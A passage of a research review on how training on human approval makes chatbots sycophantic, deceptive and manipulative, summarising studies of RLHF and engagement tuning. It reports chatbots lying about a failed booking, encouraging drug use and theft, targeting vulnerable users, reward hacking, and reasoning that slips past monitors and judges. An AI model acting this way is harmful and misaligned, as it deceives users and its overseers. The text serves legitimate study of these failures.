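Researchers already knew that training on human approval might encourage flattery. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Such a preference among raters doesn't always make the trained model more sycophantic, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when it does.

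They consider a user who says something false and a model that sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ from $\pi_0(y)$ to

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agree with the user before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. After training, the share that agree is

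$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose that a model agrees with a false claim 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction (these numbers are invented):

| Strength of training, $\beta$ | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |

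In the usual method for fitting a reward model, the gap between two answers' rewards predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a mild preference of 62 to 38. Training on such a slight preference for agreement could turn a model that agrees 30 per cent of the time into one that agrees 76 per cent of the time. The effect is smaller when the model has high confidence in the facts. If it initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the strongest training in the table would raise that to 7 per cent.

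Comparing the average rewards for agreeing and correcting answers is enough to predict whether weak training will increase agreement, but when training is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can make the prediction wrong. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, and one in ten is so charming that it gets 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training reduces agreement from 30 to 26 per cent, as the averages suggest. With $\beta$ at 2, it raises agreement to 71 per cent, because the model has learned to give the charming answer.

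To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the results more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average, and less sycophantic on the rest.

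On most of these questions, answers that corrected the user got a higher reward. The reward models were small, and Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so some of the gap may come from differences in style.

They also conjecture that the bias towards agreement should be stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do with a thumbs-up, than when a separate rater judges it. They expect this because people who hold a false belief will tend to think that an answer confirming it is correct.

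Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with the constant gap, $\lambda^*$ is 0.5, which gives both kinds of answer the same reward and keeps agreement at 30 per cent. In the example with the charming answers, $\lambda^*$ is 0.86 when $\beta$ is 2. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it.

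The penalty does not remove sycophancy the model had before training. It also needs a way to detect agreement, and if the detector is imperfect, the model may learn to agree in ways it misses. A harder problem is that many conversations where flattery does damage contain no false claim to penalise. For example, someone who asks whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner wants a judgement, and there is no reference answer to check it against.

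### Approval without correctness

A model can also earn approval by making wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and a person had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and a person had ten minutes to check it. The 45 evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

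For the reading task they tried two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from different models, and the other from judgements of arguments about similar passages. Training increased approval each time but barely improved correctness:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
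|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The untrained reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless.

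When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often, so the reward was probably at fault. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward only imitated human approval by checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more errors. But people who give thumbs-up ratings have usually spent less than three minutes checking the answer, and developers who try out a new model by hand can be fooled in the same way.

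### Trust in a model that takes the user's side

People may approve of an answer about a personal conflict because it tells them they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often AI models give such answers and how this affects people. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

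Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight turns. These are the average ratings of people who got the flattering version, compared with those who got the critical one:

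| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how human the reply sounded | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether people thought an AI or a person wrote the reply | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The difference also appeared in participants' messages to the other person. Of those who received the critical version, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received the flattering one.

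Even so, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live chats and the imagined-quarrel experiment that varied the tone, they said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to the flattering model for similar questions. They trusted its ability 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but didn't make them less susceptible to it.

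The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people giving lower ratings to a model that criticised them. Either way, a system trained on such ratings would score higher by endorsing the user.

These results are a serious problem for a reward based on reported trust. A reward for more trust, or for a high fixed target, would favour flattery, just as it favoured the assistant that sounded sure of itself. Tying the target to the model's accuracy helps when its answers are plainly right or wrong, but gives little guidance about a quarrel between friends.

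A better questionnaire probably wouldn't solve this. Cheng and colleagues used a standard one that asks about ability and integrity separately, and flattery raised the ratings for both. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A developer who asked users whether the chatbot was honest with them, and rewarded it when they said yes, could train it to flatter them.

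### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

Everyday use provides similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Claude sometimes agreed with users who believed they were the target of an elaborate conspiracy. It also wrote romantic messages for users who seemed to send them word for word and then returned to ask for more.

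Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that, for all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also tested a reward model given Anthropic-style training to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

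The ratings don't prove that people like being misled. Someone asking for help with a relationship may be more inclined to leave a thumbs-up than someone fixing a spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot says. Some people may also want to hand over a decision and be content with the result. But some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back regretting it, saying that the words were not their own and that they should have followed their intuition. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded only their initial satisfaction.

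Such conversations are rare, so they barely affect a model's average rating, and a developer watching the average could miss them. Training can still change how the model behaves in them, and chatbots trained on simulated ratings have learned to single out the users most open to manipulation.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

All this might suggest that human ratings teach models to flatter everyone. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, found a weaker and less uniform pattern. They point out that agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do, so they first classified whether each user's claim was valid. They then examined three large collections of human preferences and calculated how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable:

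| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable. Where raters did favour agreement, the user was often right. A model trained on such data might still learn to agree with users in general, including those who are wrong.

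In the last row, people on Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, the kind of question that Cheng and colleagues studied. Chatbot Arena's votes come from the public, while HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, used paid raters. Community Alignment drew on raters in five countries and was designed to study differences in values. The Meta researchers suspect that the preference for agreement depends partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge, but they didn't test this.

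Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking preference data for the kinds of claims where raters reward unwarranted agreement, and reducing the influence of those examples. This is more practical than discarding human ratings, which also carry useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People can tell when an answer ignores their question or a recipe doesn't work, and no benchmark covers everything they ask.

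### Other sources of feedback

Developers can replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written criteria, but the criteria can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on criteria that emphasised it and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values chosen at random had mixed effects.

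*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a method that uses neither human ratings nor an answer key. The method samples a group of answers to a true-or-false question while a user presses for one side. Each answer comes with a prediction of how the rest of the group will answer. An answer earns one reward for being more common than the group predicted and another for the accuracy of its prediction. If 70 per cent of the answers are "false" and the typical prediction was 50 per cent, the first reward is $\log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34$ for "false" and $\log(0.3/0.5) = -0.51$ for "true".

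On the researchers' test, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The reward doesn't depend on the user's approval, so the model can't increase it by pleasing them. But the method relies on the model's existing beliefs, so it doesn't help when those beliefs are wrong. It also requires questions with a fixed set of answers, which rules out most requests for personal advice.

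A third approach keeps the human rating but delays it. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight simulation, in which a rater judges an answer after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user acts on it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a cheap tent will keep out heavy rain. A confident "yes" may earn an immediate thumbs-up, but a rater who sees the tent leak in the simulation will mark the answer down. The regrets that Sharma and colleagues found suggest that delayed ratings would also be lower for some bad personal advice.

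Delaying the rating helps only if the person eventually notices the harm and attributes it to the advice. If a chatbot talks a user out of apologising, the user may lose a friend and blame the friend. The later rating also comes from someone the answer has already influenced, which is the same problem as judging Bob's feed by the opinions he ends up with. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction has the same limitations. Simulating the consequences adds the risk of predicting them wrongly.

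### Sycophancy in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared 14 commercial and open models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The models' rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with some Claude models close to zero. This range suggests that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy, at least in the forms this test covers. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers had released stronger models by late 2026, so the figures don't cover the leading models at the end of that year.

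The test also supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose for all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The users were invented and the messages were deliberately provocative, so ordinary conversations would probably show lower rates. A chatbot that passes a sycophancy test with no information about the user may still do worse once it remembers who they are.

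## Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

It is unclear how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from thumbs-up ratings, but in 2024 Williams and colleagues had run a cleaner experiment, in which ratings from simulated users were essentially the only reward. The simulated users were language models told to react as a particular person would.

### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They then repeated four steps:

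1. The chatbot has a batch of conversations, each from a new starting point.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth get a thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The rating in step 2 is an average. If the second model gives probability $p_k$ to the score $k$, the reward is

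$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k$$

If a simulated user is 60 per cent likely to give a reply a 7 and 40 per cent likely to give it an 8, the reward is 7.4. Because rewards can fall between whole ratings, a slightly more pleasing reply gets a slightly higher reward, and training can reinforce it.

Step 4 uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Unlike the usual form of RLHF, KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad, the form in which companies collect thumbs-up data.

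### What the chatbot learned in four settings

Williams and colleagues wrote about 128,000 starting points with the help of another model, spread over four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user with a problem such as gambling or drug use wants approval for giving in | Encourage the user, even towards theft or violence |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
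| Action advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user to try it |
| Political questions | A user asks a leading question | Agree, however extreme the view |

The untrained model mostly behaved well, except in some of the action advice and much of the political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In therapy talk, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called this a loan against her future winnings and advised her on keeping the stock records straight. In action advice, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of anti-rejection medication.

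### The failed booking

In one booking conversation, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival that runs from 20 to 25 June, but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring. The chatbot calls its ticket tool and gets an error message that includes a warning not to give incorrect information. The untrained model tells the user about a technical problem and offers to try again. The trained model says it has found a pass for 23 to 25 June at $50, inventing both the dates and the price, and asks whether to book it.

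The lie raises the rating because the simulated user dislikes errors and rates the reply immediately, whereas a real customer would discover the truth later, perhaps on arriving at the cinema. The reward therefore depends on what the user believes about the booking, and a false belief leads to a higher reward than a true one.

The chatbot's standing instructions included a note that users could not see errors and would not know about one unless the chatbot mentioned it. This hint, which a commercial assistant might not get, made the trick easier for the chatbot to find. But the untrained model had the same instructions and was honest about the error, so the hint alone doesn't explain the lying.

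In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll distinguishes this weakness from the one in therapy conversations. Any user can be fooled about a booking because the tool call is hidden, but only some would give a thumbs-up to a therapist who approves of their drug use.

### Singling out a few users

Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of their harmful behaviour, and the rest gave high ratings when it helped them resist it. The chatbot also saw notes, written as if from earlier conversations, that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

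The researchers then reduced the share of gameable users to 2 per cent. The chatbot still learned to give those users harmful advice, about as often as when there were far more of them, and treated nearly everyone else properly. In one test, it received the same message twice, with different notes about the sender, Mateo, a restaurant owner ashamed of shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes called him independent, the chatbot praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger, but when they called him gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to assert his dominance.

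An example with invented ratings shows why so small a group is enough:

| Policy | Rating from gameable users | Rating from others | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice to everyone | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Harmful advice to everyone | 8 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Harmful advice to gameable users only | 8 | 7 | 7.02 |

Targeting gets the highest ratings overall. It raises the average by only 0.08 points, but it doubles the rating in the conversations where it happens. Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, because a model needs enough examples to learn from. If they are right, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could learn to target a minority much smaller than 2 per cent.

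With these ratings, harmful advice earns a higher expected rating whenever the chatbot is more than about 56 per cent sure that the user is gameable. How well it can tell users apart therefore matters a great deal, and Williams and colleagues tested this with populations that were half gameable. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster than when the notes called them "gullible". The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may at first be more careful with someone described as gullible. When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot had difficulty in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When the openings were identical, so that it had to learn about users by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations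 with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

Deleting descriptions of vulnerability from a chatbot's memory would therefore not protect vulnerable people, because the chatbot can instead use almost any trait that correlates with their ratings. Training on paid annotators' ratings is safer in this respect. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share.

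### Safety data and a judge

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. The examples came from two public datasets in which people had marked the better of two answers. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy conversations.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Before each update, it read the top-rated conversations and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried a version that turned the rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones did not add up when they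 were combined.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter failed even though the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting nearly all the therapy conversations, but the chatbot had still learned the behaviour. Williams and colleagues think that the chatbot extrapolated from mild cases. Suppose the judge passes two replies, and only one sympathises a little with the urge to gamble. If that reply gets the higher rating, training pushes the chatbot further in that direction, towards replies that the judge would have rejected. A developer could therefore remove every harmful example and still teach harmful behaviour through the way the remaining examples are ranked.

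In booking help and action advice, the judge often missed the harm. The researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool and that hiding an error counted as deception, which stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes. But in the film festival conversation, the filtered version never mentioned the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested that the user try a short film or a trailer before paying for a whole weekend. The user would eventually have caught the original lie, but may never find out that the chatbot gave this advice because the tool had failed. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since each detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive for the next.

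The judge was more useful as a check on finished replies. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average, so a company could use it to block harmful replies before users saw them. In the other two settings, many of the replies it let through were still harmful.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse:

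| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored slightly better than the original on these tests, and the one that lied about bookings scored the same. The safety data more than halved two of the three scores but left the harmful advice in place, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the data had worked.

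Part of the explanation is that the tests measure other things, such as whether a model changes a quiz answer when the user disagrees, or praises a poem more when the user wrote it. Yet the learned behaviour did spread beyond its original setting, since a chatbot trained only on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests also lack the cue of notes about a dependent user, so nothing in them would trigger a chatbot that has learned to misbehave only with such users. Williams and colleagues expected much worse scores with the cue added, and thought a company could feasibly run tests periodically with each user's stored memory in place. Such tests would probably catch some of the harm but not the subtle steering.

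### Reasoning that excuses the advice

One of the therapy chatbots had been trained with ten per cent gameable users. The researchers then asked it to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. The reasoning almost never mentioned that the chatbot was about to recommend a dangerous drug, and usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

According to the notes in the most extreme test, the user had always opposed methamphetamine, thousands of doctors were certain he would die in agony if he took it, and he depended on the chatbot's guidance. When he asked whether he should take it, the chatbot's reasoning led it to recommend against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In another, it reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Yet when the researchers asked the same chatbot in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it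 answered no.

Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. Training had never included the scratchpad, so it had not rewarded these excuses directly. In rare cases the reasoning openly described exploiting the user's dependence. A monitor that searched for such statements would miss the much more common cases in which the reasoning sounded caring.

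The researchers acknowledge that the scratchpad may not show how the model really arrives at its answers. They also gave the chatbot unusual instructions, telling it to keep asking itself why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. The examples are a good reason not to take a chatbot's stated motives as proof of good conduct, but they are weak evidence about what its motives are.

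### Are the simulated users realistic?

One objection is that the researchers built the result into the simulated users. In the overspending conversations, for instance, they told the rating model that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, so it is unsurprising that affirming it earned high ratings.

Williams and colleagues concede that real booking tools don't fail every time. They also call the action-advice setting unrealistic, because a simulated user who does the harmful thing always enjoys it and then rates the chatbot more highly. The transplant patient reports feeling free and liberated after skipping the drug. Many real people would regret such a choice, though perhaps only after the conversation ended.

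The researchers reply that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users. Some people give high ratings to bad answers by mistake, and others may do so on purpose. Given the 2 per cent result, a few such users could be enough. The reply is strong for therapy talk, where the researchers ran that experiment. For action advice, they only infer that a chatbot could learn which users are likely to enjoy a harmful choice. The reply also depends on vulnerable people's ratings being consistent enough to learn from. Real users seldom rate anything and often do so for unrelated reasons, and this noise could hide a small group's preferences.

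Real ratings give the reply some support. Sharma and colleagues found a high share of thumbs-up ratings for risky conversations with Claude in every subject area, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect which topics people like to rate. When there were signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were well below average if the chatbot had displaced the user's moral judgement or taken over a decision, but still above average if it had distorted their view of reality. People seem to notice some kinds of harm in time to give the chatbot a low rating, but someone who has come to believe a falsehood has no reason to do so.

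### Larger models and later studies

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in these too, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, since manipulation should earn more reward over a longer horizon. Harm did not increase much, but training was so unstable that this is weak evidence of what a better method would produce.

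Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on three of the settings. Half the users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated gameable users than others, and calculated the rank correlation between this gap and the model's size:

| Setting | Correlation between size and targeting |
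|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted gameable users less than smaller ones did in therapy talk, but more in the other two settings. To find out why, the researchers changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Harm clearly decreased with size only when the researchers also stopped gameable users from writing in a more approval-seeking style than other users. Larger models seem better both at following an instruction that implies caution and at picking up a hint about what the user wants to hear.

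In therapy conversations, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, so size alone did not protect users. Safety training may also have held up better in Eshuijs and colleagues' study because of the training method, which compares five replies to the same message and mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, picks the best replies from a large batch of different conversations, so a single rare and harmful reply can enter the training data. Safe replies could also earn high ratings, for example by asking the user questions.

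A developer could not easily have predicted which models would go wrong. Three of the models showed no targeting at the start, and one of them ended up worse than smaller models in the same family. Of seven safety measures, only a sycophancy test strongly predicted the outcome, and only for action advice.

Chatbots trained for empathy have also learned to target particular users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, told a chatbot during training which simulated users wanted validation, then tested it on Reddit posts about personal quarrels. It sided with people who asked for validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It became less likely than before training to side with people who were at fault and had not asked for validation. Without information about users' wishes during training, the chatbot became more likely to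 side with everyone.

All these experiments used simulated users and models much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. Training a chatbot on real people's ratings to see whether it learns to harm them would be hard to justify ethically. Companies do have such ratings, however, and Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict real thumbs-up ratings were too easy to exploit to be used directly as a reward.

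## Meta's chat characters and other companions tuned for engagement

People can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's engineers describe 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, the last in April 2025. They say their goal was to increase engagement. Meta's account is unusually useful because the companies behind companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai reveal little about how they train their models.

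### Breadth and depth

Meta measures engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a person uses the characters. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at all:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the test group and $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods in which person $i$ was active. $S_i$ is that person's total use, and $A_i$ is 1 if they were active at all and 0 otherwise. The engineers don't say whether "use" means messages, minutes or something else.

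Meta needs both numbers because a company that looked only at depth could count the loss of casual users as an improvement. In an invented example, 40 of 100 people chat during a week, on two days each on average, and send 1,200 messages in total. Breadth is 80 active days out of 700, or 11.4 per cent, and depth is 30 messages per person who chatted. Suppose a new model puts off ten casual users, who had each chatted on one day and sent five messages. Breadth falls to 10 per cent, but depth rises to 38 messages, because the remaining 30 people send 1,150.

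### From conversations to a new model

Meta built each version by repeating five steps:

1. Collect conversations with the current model, remove private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and limit any one character to 3 per cent of the sample.
2. Show annotators a character's description and a conversation, and ask which of two replies is more engaging. Annotators also rewrite poor replies and mark needless refusals.
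3. Train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices.
4. Train the chatbot, first on the best-scoring of several replies to real messages, and later by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.
5. Give the new version to about 10 per cent of users for seven days, and compare their engagement with that of a control group.

The reward is therefore a rough prediction of what annotators find engaging, used as a proxy for what makes users come back. The reward model trained on data up to late December 2024 agreed with annotators on 75 per cent of pairs from existing conversations and 65 per cent of pairs from live ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

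Reinforcement learning holds the conversation so far fixed and rewards the model only for its next reply. The seven-day tests can still favour versions whose replies bring people back the next day, much as two-week tests of a feed can, but choosing among eight public releases selects for this only weakly.

The choice of training conversations also affects what the model learns. The engineers first considered training the model on messages whose replies got the lowest scores. But the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations, so this method picked romantic and other role-play four times too often. They switched to messages whose possible replies varied most in score. In another test, training on conversations with the latest model instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent.

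### What changed over 15 versions

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. These are the results for three of the versions:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Some of the growth came from new features. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, and the next version, in which characters could also send pictures unprompted, added another 2.1 per cent.

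The characters also became more cheerful and compliant. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25 to under 18 per cent. Needless refusals of users' requests fell from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. Characters also stayed in role more consistently, breaking their instructions in 5.8 per cent of replies by V8, down from 26.6 per cent in V2. Most users would welcome these changes, but a chatbot that has learned to flatter would also sound more positive and lecture less, and none of the measures the engineers describe distinguishes warmth from sycophancy.

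Meta mixed general training data into the process to preserve the model's other abilities, with partial success. These are V7's scores beside those of the Llama model it came from:

| Test | Original model | V7 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 |

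Meta's engineers describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being. They tracked emojis, lists and walls of text from version to version, but they report no measure of users' well-being, loneliness or dependence. Their tests were a good opportunity to measure these, because Meta was already assigning users at random to different versions and could have surveyed a sample of each group.

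### The failure of V12

Before releasing a version, the engineers calculate its win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the previous version's reply to the same message. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent. V12 had a win rate of 70.7 per cent on users' conversations, so it looked like the biggest advance yet. On conversations from internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7 per cent. When real users tried it, breadth barely changed and depth fell.

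V12 had learned to write replies that the reward model overrated in situations where its predictions were unreliable, which is a form of reward hacking. V11 and V12 had also used more emojis, so Meta's engineers changed their instructions to annotators to reduce them. They also decided to keep win rates below 65 per cent, ideally around 60, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The next three versions followed these rules, and engagement rose again.

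These rules protect the company from a reward model that mispredicts engagement, but they don't protect users from an accurate one. The engineers recognised V12 as a failure because people used it less. If V12 had made lonely users feel guilty about leaving, and depth had gone up, the same tests would have counted it as a success.

Correcting the reward doesn't always correct the behaviour. In one experiment, engineers deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The engineers now clean up the training conversations as well.

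### Thumbs-ups and continued conversation

Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. These predictions seemed promising, since they mostly agreed with the annotators about which versions were better. The engineers nevertheless decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

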